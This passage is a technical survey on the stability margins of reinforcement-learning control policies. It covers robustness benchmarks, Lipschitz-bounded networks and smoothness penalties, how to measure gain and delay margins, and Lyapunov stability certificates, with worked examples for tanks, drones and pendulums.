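One of the changes multiplies the force of every actuator by a constant, which changes the loop gain by the same factor, much like a gain margin test. For the three walking robots, the most severe settings are 0.6 and 1.4, or −4.4 and +2.9 dB. Both are milder than the customary 6 dB requirement in flight control.

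A second set of 44 configurations tested one kind of change at a time on a hopping robot. It was hard to tell from a method's stated purpose where it would do best. Domain randomization, which had varied only gravity, body shape and actuator strength by 10%, did best on changes to the plant but also on delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts measurements, did best on both corrupted measurements and corrupted actions. A loop whose Nyquist plot stays well away from the point −1 tolerates changes in both gain and phase, which may be why robustness to one carried over to the other. ATLA-SA also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the standard algorithm it builds on, so its lead may partly reflect the extra training.

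Delay remained a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest algorithm of each type, ATLA-SA for simulator training and RORL for recorded data, on the hopping robot under conditions based on a real humanoid robot. Changes to the plant lowered the score most, but delaying actions by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) lowered it by about two-thirds on its own. On a simulated humanoid with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes.

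Combined changes hurt performance more than any single change in both of the following tests, and both algorithms fell below half their normal score. The hopping robot faced altered friction, mass and actuator strength together with pushes, noisy commands and delay. A robot arm pushing an object faced changes to the plant, noisy measurements, an irregular control rate and a displaced goal.

High scores also hid other problems. In a drawer-opening task, two methods each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one kept joint strain within the limit in 84% of them and the other in none. None of the benchmark's 273 configurations includes another controller that reacts to the policy, so the benchmark doesn't measure how these algorithms would perform alongside one.

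## Limiting a policy's gain and smoothing its actions

Training under varied or hostile conditions changes a policy's gain only indirectly. An engineer can also limit the gain directly by bounding the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a tank policy that responds only to the latest measurement, this constant is the steepest slope on the graph of commanded flow against level, so the policy's gain can't exceed it at any operating point.

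### Why trained policies chatter

Trained policies often chatter, jumping between very different actions while the plant barely moves. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues reproduced this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), on a problem without noise or complicated dynamics. The policy receives its distance from a target, and the best action equals that distance. The trained policies instead behaved almost like switches, taking a large action in one direction or the other, and oscillated around the target.

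Rewards for small errors favour high gains. Simulators add to the problem. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that simulated motors can usually produce any torque instantly, so training does not penalise violent switching. Mysore and colleagues found that chattering is more likely when a network acts much faster than the plant responds. *LipsNet* attributes fluctuating actions to the policy network's high Lipschitz constant.

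A policy that switches between two actions according to the sign of the error has unlimited gain at zero error, so any delay makes the loop oscillate. Suppose such a policy raises or lowers the level in a tank by 1 cm per second, and its measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late. The level then swings 0.2 cm to either side of the set point every 0.8 seconds and never settles.

A much milder policy can cause the same problem when another controller acts on the same tank. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the tank is stable up to a total gain of 7.85. A policy with a slope of 7 for errors up to 1 cm and a slope of 1 beyond that is stable alone, but a second controller with a gain of 2 and the same delay raises the total slope near the set point to 9. Large errors still shrink, because the total slope there is only 3, but the level ends up oscillating by about 1.4 cm to either side of the set point.

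### Penalties on action changes

One remedy is to penalise abrupt actions during training. Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, subtracts two terms from the training objective. The first is the distance between consecutive actions. The second is the distance between the action for a measured state and the action for a slightly perturbed copy of that state.

A quadrotor drone flown by policies trained with CAPS drew an average of 4.9 amps in flight, compared with 22.9 under Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller with a carefully tuned reward. Its average tracking error was higher, at 9.3 degrees per second compared with 5.2. Every policy trained with CAPS was fit to fly.

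Chen and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the policy, which measures how sharply its actions depend on its inputs:

maximise J(π) − λ E[‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²]

Here J is the expected reward, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On a simulated humanoid robot, the penalty cut a measure of action jitter from 42.2 to 3.2, while the reward for following commands fell from 28.9 to 26.0. A penalty five times stronger made the robot sluggish, which lowered the reward to 16.1. *DAMP* (2026) still uses the same penalty for a walking humanoid.

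Neither penalty guarantees a limit on the gain. Chen and colleagues wanted to limit the largest gradient over all states, but computing it is intractable, so they penalise the average over states visited in training. That average can be small even if the policy is steep in some states. For example, if a tank policy has a slope of 1 in 99.9% of the sampled states and 20 in the rest, its root-mean-square slope is only 1.18. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the loop is unstable wherever the slope is 20, and a new counterpart may push the level into that region.

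A given penalty strength λ doesn't correspond to a particular gain either. For a policy with one input and one output that adds Gaussian exploration noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to its actions, the expected penalty is proportional to (slope/σ)². Doubling σ therefore lets the slope double without increasing the expected penalty.

Limits on how fast the actions change are easier to interpret. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for a humanoid's upper and lower body, and makes a training run more likely to end as the robot approaches or exceeds them. In simulation, upper-body actions changed at an average of 0.65 radians per second, compared with 1.76 under the gradient penalty and 1.72 under ordinary smoothness rewards. These limits also apply only during training, and they don't limit the gain for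 small errors, because a policy's actions stay within a rate limit if the oscillation is small enough, no matter how steep the policy is.

### Bounds built into the network

The other remedy is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value, whatever the reward or the training data. The simplest bound comes from the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any input, and common activation functions such as ReLU never have a slope above one. The network therefore can't amplify a change by more than the product of its layers' norms:

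Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

Three layers whose weight matrices each have a norm of 2 give a bound of 8 on the policy's gain. Spectral normalization enforces such a bound during training by dividing each weight matrix by its norm, then multiplying the result by the norm the engineer wants.

The product of the layer norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same signal by its maximum gain. Suppose a network has two separate channels. The first and third layers multiply the first channel by 2 and the second by 0.5, and the middle layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is 8. But the first channel's overall gain is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the second's is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

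A tighter method analyses all the layers at once. It assumes that each activation function has a slope between zero and one, and searches for the smallest bound consistent with every layer. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices, and would find the correct value of 2 in this example. But the matrices grow with the number of units in the network, so the computation soon becomes slow. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) cites several attempts since 2019 to compute such bounds faster. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large network.

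Some newer layers have a tighter bound built in, so engineers don't have to solve a semidefinite program during training. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares several. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every input. Sandwich layers place an activation function between two matrices and bound the combination, so an individual matrix can have a norm above one.

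### From aircraft models to Lipschitz-bounded policies

A simple bound on a policy's gain can be restrictive. In an early attempt, *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) used the small-gain theorem to choose the bound for a policy controlling an aircraft model. The model had an L2 gain of 30.8, so the policy's gain had to stay below 1/30.8, or about 0.032. They limited each of the policy's three layers to a norm of 0.31, for a product of 0.030, and the resulting policy performed poorly. The layers of an ordinary policy for the same task had norms of 9.6, 9.4 and 2.4, for a product of about 217.

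The second method normalised only the hidden layers and checked stability after training. The resulting policy performed about as well as the ordinary one, but its output layer, which was not normalised, grew to a norm of 24. An engineer who wants to limit a policy's gain therefore has to include every layer in the bound.

Later experiments used looser limits and better layers. Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing up a simulated pendulum and hold it upright. An unrestricted policy scored −153, and one made of Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored slightly worse, at −157. When measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum up. It also kept the pendulum up, with small oscillations, under deliberately misleading measurements that made the unrestricted policy fail. Lowering the bound to 3 made performance worse.

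They also compared layer types on the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. The last two columns give the smallest image disturbance that made the policy lose.

| Policy | Lipschitz bound | Normal score | Random noise | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | none | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
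| Cayley layers | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |

With a bound of 10, spectral normalization produced a Pong policy that lost nearly every point, while Sandwich layers barely reduced performance in normal play and withstood attacks at least ten times larger than the unrestricted policy could. The type of layer therefore matters as much as the bound. The pendulum's delay test is closer to a stability margin than the Pong test, which measures sensitivity to measurement errors.

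The best bound can depend on the conditions. *Neural-ESO* (2026) combines a neural network with an observer that estimates disturbances, and reports the average tracking error for four Lipschitz constants:

| Lipschitz constant | Conditions as in training | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

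Tuning the constant only under familiar conditions would favor 1.0, although 0.5 gives less than half the error under unfamiliar conditions. A new automated system on the same plant also creates unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to set the constant below the value with the best training score.

### Plants that need a minimum gain

A low gain isn't always safe. Consider the unstable plant

dx/dt = x + u

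With u = −kx, the error grows at a rate of 1 − k, so the loop is stable only if k is above 1. If a nonlinear policy responds only to the present state, gives no action at zero error and has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, its action is never larger than L|x|, which is too small to cancel the growth. Similarly, Takase and colleagues couldn't use their first method on a pendulum because, without control, the pendulum is unstable and has no finite L2 gain.

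Delay adds an upper limit on the gain. If measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late, this plant is stable for gains between 1 and 7.2. Requiring a 6 dB gain margin in both directions narrows the range to between 2 and 3.6. A Lipschitz bound can enforce the upper limit but not the lower one, so the engineer has to check separately that the policy's gain near the set point is at least 2. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the stable range is only 1 to 2.5, and no gain has a 6 dB margin in both directions.

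A second controller makes the conflict worse. Suppose two identical controllers must each be able to hold the plant alone, with a 6 dB margin against a loss of gain. Each then needs a gain of at least 2. When both run with a delay of 0.2 seconds, their total gain is at least 4, and the margin against an increase in gain is at most 5.1 dB. Changing the bound on each controller's gain can't solve this, so the operator has to shorten the delay or make each controller reduce its gain while the other is running.

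### The lag cost of smoothing

Engineers often smooth a policy's actions with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. A first-order filter with a cutoff frequency f_c adds a phase lag of arctan(f/f_c) at frequency f. If the cutoff is 20 Hz and the loop's crossover frequency is 5 Hz, the lag at crossover is arctan(0.25), or 14 degrees, and the filter reduces the gain there by only 3%. This lag would reduce a phase margin of 45 degrees to about 31. If another automated system on the plant then raised the crossover to 10 Hz, the same filter would add 27 degrees of lag.

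Another risk of adding a filter after training is that the policy was trained without the filter's lag. Mysore and colleagues put several filters on the output of a well-trained policy for their simple target problem. Two caused overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place can also fail unless the policy receives past measurements and actions, for the same reason as with delay. With that history, Mysore and colleagues had some success on simple tasks but not on the drone.

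A policy can also learn to be its own filter. Many policies receive their previous action as an input, including those that Chen and colleagues and Panchal and colleagues trained. A penalty on action changes then rewards staying close to the previous action. Suppose a tank policy acts 50 times per second and computes

uₜ = 0.98uₜ₋₁ − 0.04xₜ

The policy's actions change slowly, and the network's Lipschitz constant is only 0.98. But when the error x stays constant, the action builds up to −2x, the same as the original controller with a gain of 2. The slow build-up acts as a filter with a time constant of about one second. With no other delay, this filter cuts the phase margin from about 90 degrees to 39, and adding an identical controller reduces it to 28.

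This policy would get a better smoothness score than the original, even though its stability margin is much smaller. A policy without memory can reduce its action changes only by responding less strongly, which doesn't add lag. An engineer who applies a smoothness penalty to a policy with memory should therefore measure the phase of the policy's response as well as its gain.

### Choosing the bound from the loop-gain requirement

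For a loop like the tank, where the controllers' gains add together, an engineer can choose the bound before training:

1. Find the highest total gain that meets the margin requirement, using the longest expected delay and including the lag of any filters. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a 6 dB gain margin and a phase margin of 45 degrees both limit the tank's total gain to 3.93.
2. Subtract the highest gains that the counterparts may have. One counterpart with a gain of 2 leaves 1.93 for the learned controller. If four identical learned controllers share the tank instead, each can have 0.98.
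3. Find the lowest acceptable gain with the helpful counterparts switched off, from the plant's instability or the largest tolerable error. If it is above the figure from step 2, no training method can meet both requirements.
4. Convert the limit into the network's units. If the network receives the level error divided by 5 cm and its output is multiplied by 4 cm per second, a limit of 1.93 becomes 1.93 × 5/4 = 2.41. Training software often rescales measurements using running averages, so the engineer must freeze that scaling first.
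5. Build the policy from layers that enforce the bound, and train it at that value and at several lower ones. Compare the resulting margins as well as the rewards.

Step 2 has to include any fast inner loop between the policy and the motors. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, study robots whose policy sets target joint positions while a simple fixed controller drives the joints towards them. For one joint, the total stiffness is

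K = K_p(1 − αJ)

where K_p is the inner controller's stiffness, J is the slope of the policy's output with respect to the joint position and α scales that output. Reducing J to zero still leaves a stiffness of K_p. To go lower, the policy needs a positive slope, so that the target moves with the joint when something pushes it. He and Nakamura therefore limit the total stiffness, with a different limit for each direction, though they too enforce it through a penalty.

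If the policy has memory, the engineer needs to bound how much the action changes per unit of measurement and per unit of previous action. If these bounds are c and ρ, with ρ below 1, the policy's L2 gain is at most c/(1 − ρ). For the slow tank policy, this gives 0.04/(1 − 0.98) = 2, which is the gain to use in step 2. Step 1 should include the lag that the memory adds.

The engineer can check whether the bound allows enough gain by comparing it with the gain of a linear controller for the same plant. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, start training from an LQ regulator and set the policy's bound at or slightly above the size of that regulator's gain. On a shared plant, the LQ regulator may need more gain than step 2 allows. Raising the bound would then use up the margin reserved for the counterparts,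 so the engineer should first try to shorten the delay or retune a counterpart.

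## Measuring the margins of a finished policy

A bound on a policy's gain doesn't show how much margin the finished loop has. Someone has to measure that on the frozen policy, with the delays, filters and counterparts it will work with. The test runs in this order:

1. Find the operating points, where the plant, the policy and the counterparts settle together.
2. Linearise the policy at each operating point.
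3. Compute the frequency response of the whole loop and read off the margins.
4. Insert a gain factor or a delay into the loop, in a full simulation or on the plant if that is safe, and raise it until an oscillation grows.
5. Repeat this with larger disturbances and at other operating points and counterpart settings.
6. Report the smallest margin found, with a statement of confidence.

Steps 2 and 3 are quick but describe only small movements. Step 4 is slower and includes the nonlinear behaviour. If its results differ from those of steps 2 and 3 for small disturbances, the linear calculation probably omits something, such as a filter or a delay.

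### Linearising the policy

A policy doesn't always settle at its set point. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) reports flight tests of a small fixed-wing drone with a policy trained in simulation. The drone held its roll and pitch angles with a steady offset that had not appeared in the simulator. An engineer should therefore let the loop settle and linearise the policy at the point where it settles.

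Linearising a policy means finding how much each action changes for a small change in each input. Bøhn and colleagues varied one input at a time around level flight and compared the slopes with the gains of a standard autopilot. The policy's slope was 3.32 for pitch error and 0.223 for pitch rate, while the autopilot's gains were 1.08 and 0.031. The stronger response to pitch error makes the loop more aggressive and the stronger response to pitch rate adds damping, so the gains alone don't show which controller has the larger margin.

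The analysis also shows two ways in which a local slope can mislead. The policy's response to accumulated error reversed direction near level flight, so the slope there had the opposite sign to the response over a wider range. The policy also received its last ten sets of measurements, including its own previous actions, and those actions had the strongest effect on the next one. Varying one input while holding the history constant leaves out this effect. For the slow tank policy that acted as its own filter, such a test gives a gain of 0.04 instead of 2.

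To include the memory, the engineer linearises with respect to every past input as well. If the result is

uₜ = Σ aⱼuₜ₋ⱼ + Σ bⱼyₜ₋ⱼ

where y is the measurement, and the policy acts every h seconds, its frequency response is

C(ω) = Σ bⱼe^(−iωhj) / (1 − Σ aⱼe^(−iωhj))

With a recurrent network, the internal memory has to be linearised along with the inputs and outputs.

Some tasks have no operating point. *SALSA-RL* (2025) applies local stability analysis to a simulated two-legged walker and finds it unstable for most of an episode, although it keeps walking. For a repeated movement like walking, the engineer can instead measure whether a small deviation grows from one stride to the next.

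### The frequency response of the whole loop

An engineer can calculate the loop's frequency response, L, by combining the policy's response with those of the plant, the delays and any counterparts. An engineer can also measure L while the loop is running, by adding a small test signal to the policy's command. At each frequency, L is minus the ratio of the policy's command, before the test signal is added, to the command sent to the plant.

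Measuring the margins is worthwhile because the plant model may be wrong. Bøhn and colleagues flew a drone with a conventional controller and added a 15-second signal, sweeping from 8 to 12 hertz, to the actuator commands. The simulator's model was based partly on wind-tunnel tests but still differed significantly from the recorded data, particularly in the pitching moment. That error would affect any margin computed from the model.

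The frequency response also gives the most damaging combination of gain and phase changes. For the loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees, Seiler and colleagues compute a destabilising factor of 1.128 − 0.483i at 1.94 radians per second, which is a gain increase of 23% and a lag of 23 degrees. They also show how to build a filter with this effect, which an engineer can insert into a full nonlinear simulation to check the linear result.

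The margin depends on where the engineer breaks the loop. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) analyses a conventional aircraft controller that tolerates any increase in gain at its control inputs, but an increase of at most 32 dB at the yaw-rate measurement. That margin is ample, but a test at the inputs alone would not have revealed the limit.

A linear model fitted to the closed loop can show that the loop is stable without giving its margin. In *Learning-based Trajectory Tracking for Bird-inspired Flapping-Wing Robots*, Cai, Sangli and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to fly a simulated robot bird along a path, then fitted a third-order model from the desired position to the actual position. All the model's poles were stable, but so are those of Doyle's LQG loop, which fails when its gain rises by 1%. Finding the bird's margin would have required breaking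 the loop or repeating the fit with added gain and delay.

### Raising gain or delay until the loop oscillates

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, measured margins entirely by simulation. Their network sets the four gains of a conventional missile autopilot according to angle of attack, speed and height. They inserted a gain factor k before the actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable. Then they did the same with a delay Δt and read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation. The margins are

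gain margin = 20 log₁₀ k decibels

phase margin = 360 f Δt degrees

The second formula works because a pure delay doesn't change the loop gain, so the oscillation starts at the crossover frequency. The tank with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.2 seconds starts to oscillate at 0.318 hertz when another 0.585 seconds of delay is added. The formula gives a phase margin of 67 degrees, the same as the frequency response.

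The missile had more than 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin at heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, and Shin and colleagues report similar results at other set points. However, they only raised the gain. A full test would lower it as well, because the airframe is unstable without control and too little gain could also be dangerous. They also tried errors of up to 40% in the aerodynamic coefficients, but in a separate test of how well the missile followed commands.

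*Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) used a binary search to reduce the number of tests. The search starts in the middle of a range of delays and moves up if the loop is stable or down if it isn't. It assumes that more delay always brings the loop closer to instability, but this assumption can fail when only one of several controllers is delayed. With the weak counterpart described earlier, the tank was unstable at a delay of 1 second but stable at 2. A binary search from 0 to 4 seconds would test 2 seconds first, move up because the tank is stable there, and end near 3 seconds. Raising the delay from zero in small steps would find the limit at 0.44 seconds.

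Short training and test runs can both hide instability. Turchetta and colleagues balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm, and counted a five-second run as stable if both angles stayed within a few degrees of the target during the last second. In longer simulations, some controllers that had passed this test proved unsuitable. *React to Surprises* (2025) describes learned controllers for Doyle's plant that appeared stable over the length of a training run, but this is no evidence that they would be stable over longer runs.

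A tester can estimate the stability limit from how fast the oscillation dies away, without long runs or instability. In the tank with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the decay rate is 0.95 per second when the inserted gain factor is 3, and 0.41 per second when it is 3.5. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a factor of 3.88, close to the true limit of 3.93. The tester can therefore stop at 3.5, which is especially useful on hardware.

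### Larger disturbances

A policy's gain can rise with the size of the error. Suppose a tank policy has a slope of 2 for errors up to 1 cm and a slope of 10 beyond that, with a delay of 0.2 seconds. For an oscillation of a given size, its effective gain is the size of the swing in the commanded flow divided by the size of the swing in the level, counting only the main frequency. This approximation gives:

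| Oscillation to either side of the set point | Effective gain (per second) | Gain margin | Further delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 cm | 2.0 | 11.9 dB | 0.585 s |
| 2 cm | 5.1 | 3.7 dB | 0.106 s |
| 3 cm | 6.7 | 1.4 dB | 0.036 s |
| 5 cm | 8.0 | unstable | unstable |

Linearising this policy at the set point gives only the first row. A counterpart that trips or switches mode could push the level far enough for the oscillation to grow.

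Li, Öztürk and colleagues (2019), in *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations*, found a similar gap between small and large movements. They trained a network to imitate optimal flight paths for a quadrotor drone and computed a delay margin of 63.8 ms at hover. They then simulated an aggressive manoeuvre with delays of 0, 18 and 36 ms. At 36 ms, little more than half the computed margin, the drone could neither follow the path nor hover at the end of it. They note that the computed margin mostly describes hovering.

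They don't isolate the cause, but limits on thrust may have contributed. In their model, the thrust on each side can fall only about 8% below its hovering value before it reaches its minimum. Such a limit can make recovery impossible even if the local margin is large. For example, if the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u has u limited to between −1 and 1, no controller can bring x back to zero once its magnitude exceeds 1.

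On a stable plant, a limit can stop an oscillation from growing. The loop then keeps oscillating at a constant amplitude, which a tester may mistake for stability. The tester can avoid this mistake by starting from a small disturbance and watching whether it grows.

Limits also change which parts of a controller are active. *Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) computes a conventional controller's margins for every combination of active and inactive limits. Ten limits would give 1,024 combinations. The calculation assumes each combination stays fixed, so it doesn't cover rapid switching between combinations.

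### Simultaneous changes and counterpart settings

When counterparts share the plant, the engineer has to insert the gain factor in more than one place. For example, a learned controller and a counterpart might both act on the tank, each with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the factor multiplies only the learned controller's command, to test how much the policy's own gain can change, the loop tolerates 9.3 dB. If it multiplies the total flow from both controllers, to test plant changes that affect both, the loop tolerates only 5.9 dB.

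If the controllers act through different inputs, there may be no single place to insert the factor. *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026) warns that classical gain and phase margins don't carry over to systems with several inputs and outputs, such as grids with many inverters. The multi-loop disk margin covers independent changes at all the chosen points. Seiler and colleagues found that the spinning satellite's disk margin halves to 0.05, which allows gain changes of only about 5%, when its two measurements can vary as well as its two inputs. In their model of an aircraft's pitch control, the disk margin is 0.77 at the plant input and 0.43 when an aerodynamic force and moment can vary too.

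The engineer then repeats these tests with different counterpart settings, including each counterpart switched off, at its highest gain and at its longest delay. Intermediate delays also need testing, as the weak counterpart showed. There are soon too many combinations to test them all, since sixteen parameters with only two values each give 65,536.

A computer can search for the worst combination, but the true worst case may be worse than anything it finds. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) gives an example for a conventional drone controller with 16 uncertain parameters. The worst cases found by search met the requirements of 2 dB and 17.5 degrees, but separately calculated lower bounds on the margins suggested that the true worst-case phase margin might fall short. When the two methods lead to different conclusions,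 the engineer should report both figures.

### Stating the confidence

Random sampling gives a weaker but simpler statement. If an engineer measures the margin at n randomly drawn settings, then with 95% confidence, the share of all settings with a smaller margin than the smallest one found is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 59 settings this is 5%, and with 299 it is 1%. The statement applies only to counterparts within the range the engineer sampled, and only under the probabilities used to sample them. It doesn't limit how bad the remaining settings are.

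The same formula applies to runs that either pass or fail. If a controller passes 25 independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 11%. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) bounds the probability that a policy is stable using both the number of runs and their length. The bound improves as either increases, and rises sharply once the runs exceed a minimum length.

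### Evidence from hardware

Turchetta and colleagues tested whether choosing controllers by an estimated margin helps on real equipment. In simulation, they trained five controllers for reward alone, five for reward and delay margin, and five for reward and lower gain margin, which is how far the gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable. They then ran each controller five times on a real pendulum.

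| Training objective | Failures on the real pendulum | Failures with 2 g added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 84% |
| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% |

They suggest that the gain margin worked better because its estimates were less noisy. They also trained two controllers directly on the pendulum, one for reward alone and one that also used lower gain margins estimated from hardware runs. With 9 grams added, the controller trained for reward alone always failed and the other never did. These results show that margins can be estimated without a model. But each controller was a linear formula with four adjustable numbers, so the results don't show how well the method works for a neural policy.

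Bøhn and colleagues did not measure a margin for their neural policy, but its flights on the fixed-wing drone provide some evidence about it. In the first flights, the drone oscillated so strongly, especially in pitch, that they had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it in the air. They suspected that the simulator had too much natural damping and cut its pitch damping by a factor of ten, which helped only somewhat. The policy had trained with a delay of 10 ms, their estimate for the real system. When they raised the delay in simulation, similar oscillations appeared. Training a new policy with a delay of 100 ms almost eliminated the oscillations in flight.

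A delay test on the first policy could therefore have revealed the problem before take-off. The local gains that Bøhn and colleagues published are for the later policy, so they don't explain the first policy's oscillation.

*Closed-loop stability analysis of deep reinforcement learning controlled systems with experimental validation* (2024) approximates a trained policy with a polynomial, then uses the polynomial to calculate how far the system's physical parameters can change before control fails. Experimental results from the real machine matched the analysis.

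Few researchers published margin measurements for neural policies in 2025 or 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) includes gain and delay margins among its criteria for comparing controllers. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes how close the loop comes to the point −1 when training leaves out a small motor lag, but its learned controller is a set of fixed gains. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) gives a frozen walking policy a wide range of commands and fits a model to the robot's responses, but the model predicts movement, energy use and posture, not a stability margin.

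On a plant where nobody may add gain or delay, an engineer can still watch for signs that the margin is shrinking. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement tends to resemble the one before. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on 247 flights of a drone with a conventional controller and damaged propellers. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding flight. They calculated the correlation between successive rotor-speed measurements. A correlation from flights with 10% damage had a 59% chance of exceeding one from undamaged flights, and with 15% damage the chance was 76%.

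This method needs no model of the drone, only a record of healthy behaviour for comparison. A loop that starts with little margin may become unstable before the correlation changes noticeably. A rising correlation also doesn't show how much margin is left or which part of the system has changed.

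## Proving that one learned controller is stable

A stability certificate covers every state in a stated region, whereas tests of a policy cover only the disturbances and settings that someone tried. The certificate applies to a model of the plant, and whether it guarantees a stability margin depends on how much model error the proof allows.

### A Lyapunov function for one state

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, with a controller that computes −2x and clips the result to between −1 and 1. Try V = x². Its rate of change is 2x(x + u), which gives two cases:

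- if |x| is at most 0.5, the controller doesn't clip the command, and V changes at a rate of −2x²;
- if |x| is larger, the rate is −2|x|(1 − |x|), which is negative as long as |x| is below 1.

V therefore falls from every starting point between −1 and 1 except zero, and the state converges to zero. With more state variables, the proven region is a level set, which contains all the states where V is at most some value c. The proof uses a level set rather than a box because the state can't leave a level set unless V rises, but it can leave a box while V is falling.

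The proof holds only for this exact plant. If a worn actuator delivers only 80% of each command, the controller can recover only from states below 0.8. A state of 0.9 then diverges, although the certificate covers it. On the tank without delay, V = x² proves stability for gains of both 2 and 2,000. The higher gain makes V fall a thousand times faster but cuts the delay margin from 0.785 seconds to 0.785 milliseconds. Doyle's LQG loop also has a Lyapunov function, yet a 2% rise in gain destabilises it.

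To prove a margin, the engineer has to check the inequality for every plant in a set. If the actuator may deliver anything from 75% to 125% of the command, V = x² still satisfies the inequality, but only for states below 0.75.

### Learning the function and searching for counterexamples

For a neural policy on a nonlinear plant, it is rarely possible to guess a suitable V. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao proposed training a second network to serve as V, together with the policy, for plants with known equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a recent version:

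1. Start V as a simple bowl, proportional to the squared distance from the set point. Subtract each network's output at the set point, so that V and the action are exactly zero there.
2. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is too small or falls too slowly.
3. Hold both networks fixed and search for counterexamples, which are states that violate the conditions. One way is to move each sampled state in the direction that increases the penalty.
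4. Add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain.
5. When the search finds no more, run a solver that divides the region into boxes. For each box, it computes an interval that contains every value V and its rate of change can take there. If the whole interval meets the conditions, the box passes. If not, the solver splits the box and tries again. A tiny box that still fails supplies new counterexamples, and training resumes.

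Only the fifth step proves anything, and it fails near the set point. V and its rate of change both approach zero there, so every interval contains zero. Hu and colleagues exclude a small ball around the set point and use a linear approximation inside it. That argument needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed loop's equations. They use the largest value from a dense set of samples, so this part of the certificate depends on an estimate.

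The rate at which V must fall is another setting that engineers could mistake for a stability margin. Hu and colleagues warn that requiring V to fall quickly forces the policy towards high gains, which would reduce the delay margin on the tank.

Interval solvers are one of several ways to do the final check. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, 2025) use polynomial conditions that can describe a network exactly. They trained a network to imitate a predictive controller that was too slow for the computer on a small two-wheeled balancing robot. After certifying a region around the upright position, they ran the network on the robot, where it outperformed an LQ regulator. The proof assumes that the gears have no backlash, but the real gears do, so it does not cover the real robot, although the experiment is good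 evidence that the controller works there.

### Writing a margin into the proof

Quadratic constraints can include uncertainty. Each one replaces a complicated component with an inequality that its input v and output w always satisfy. For a ReLU or tanh unit, the output lies between zero and the input, so w(v − w) ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank's policy is u = −x − tanh(x). With V = x² and w = tanh(x), V changes at a rate of −2x² − 2xw. By the constraint, xw is at least w², so the rate is at most −2x² − 2w², and the tank is stable. The proof uses only this constraint on tanh, so it holds for every function that satisfies it.

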